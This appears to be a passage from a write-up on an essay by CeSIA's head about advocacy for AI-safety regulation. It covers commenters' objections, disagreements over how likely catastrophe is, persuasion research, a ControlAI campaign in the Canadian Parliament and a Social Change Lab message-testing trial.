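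Others thought the essay asked for too much too early. One commenter argued that lawmakers shouldn't legislate on hypothetical dangers, and that effective rules would come only after something had gone wrong. The essay also discusses the policy writer Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks a clumsy government is likely to lock in bad rules. The CeSIA head traces most of their disagreement to how likely each thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk near 50 per cent will accept a lot of bad regulation to reduce it, unlike someone who puts it near 1 per cent.

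In his essay, the CeSIA head cites an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He takes this as a reason to repeat the message, but a sceptical funder could take it to mean that each advocacy conversation changes very little. The experiment is weak evidence for either reading because the participants were voters, not officials, who hear arguments as part of their job and sometimes need only a reason to act on what they already think.

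One employee of the campaign group ControlAI, working alone on the Canadian Parliament, got a cross-party group of MPs to sign a public statement about superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. The hearings may not lead to a law, but if one person can do that where nobody had tried before, the next advocate may achieve much more in Ottawa than in Washington, where dozens already work. The head of CeSIA says people often tell him that an institution is "already covered", and he then finds that the coverage was one talk in 2023.

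A professional advocate who had worked in corporate lobbying agreed with most of the essay but defended research into messages. Companies test their messages before using them, and a message that works on one audience can put off another. The commenter described a Social Change Lab trial that compared eleven possible harms from AI, with about 3,500 participants. Extinction resonated least. Job losses were the harm people most often raised themselves, but were among the weakest at getting them to act. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. A group about to spend millions on a campaign about jobs or human extinction would probably benefit from paying for a similar study first.
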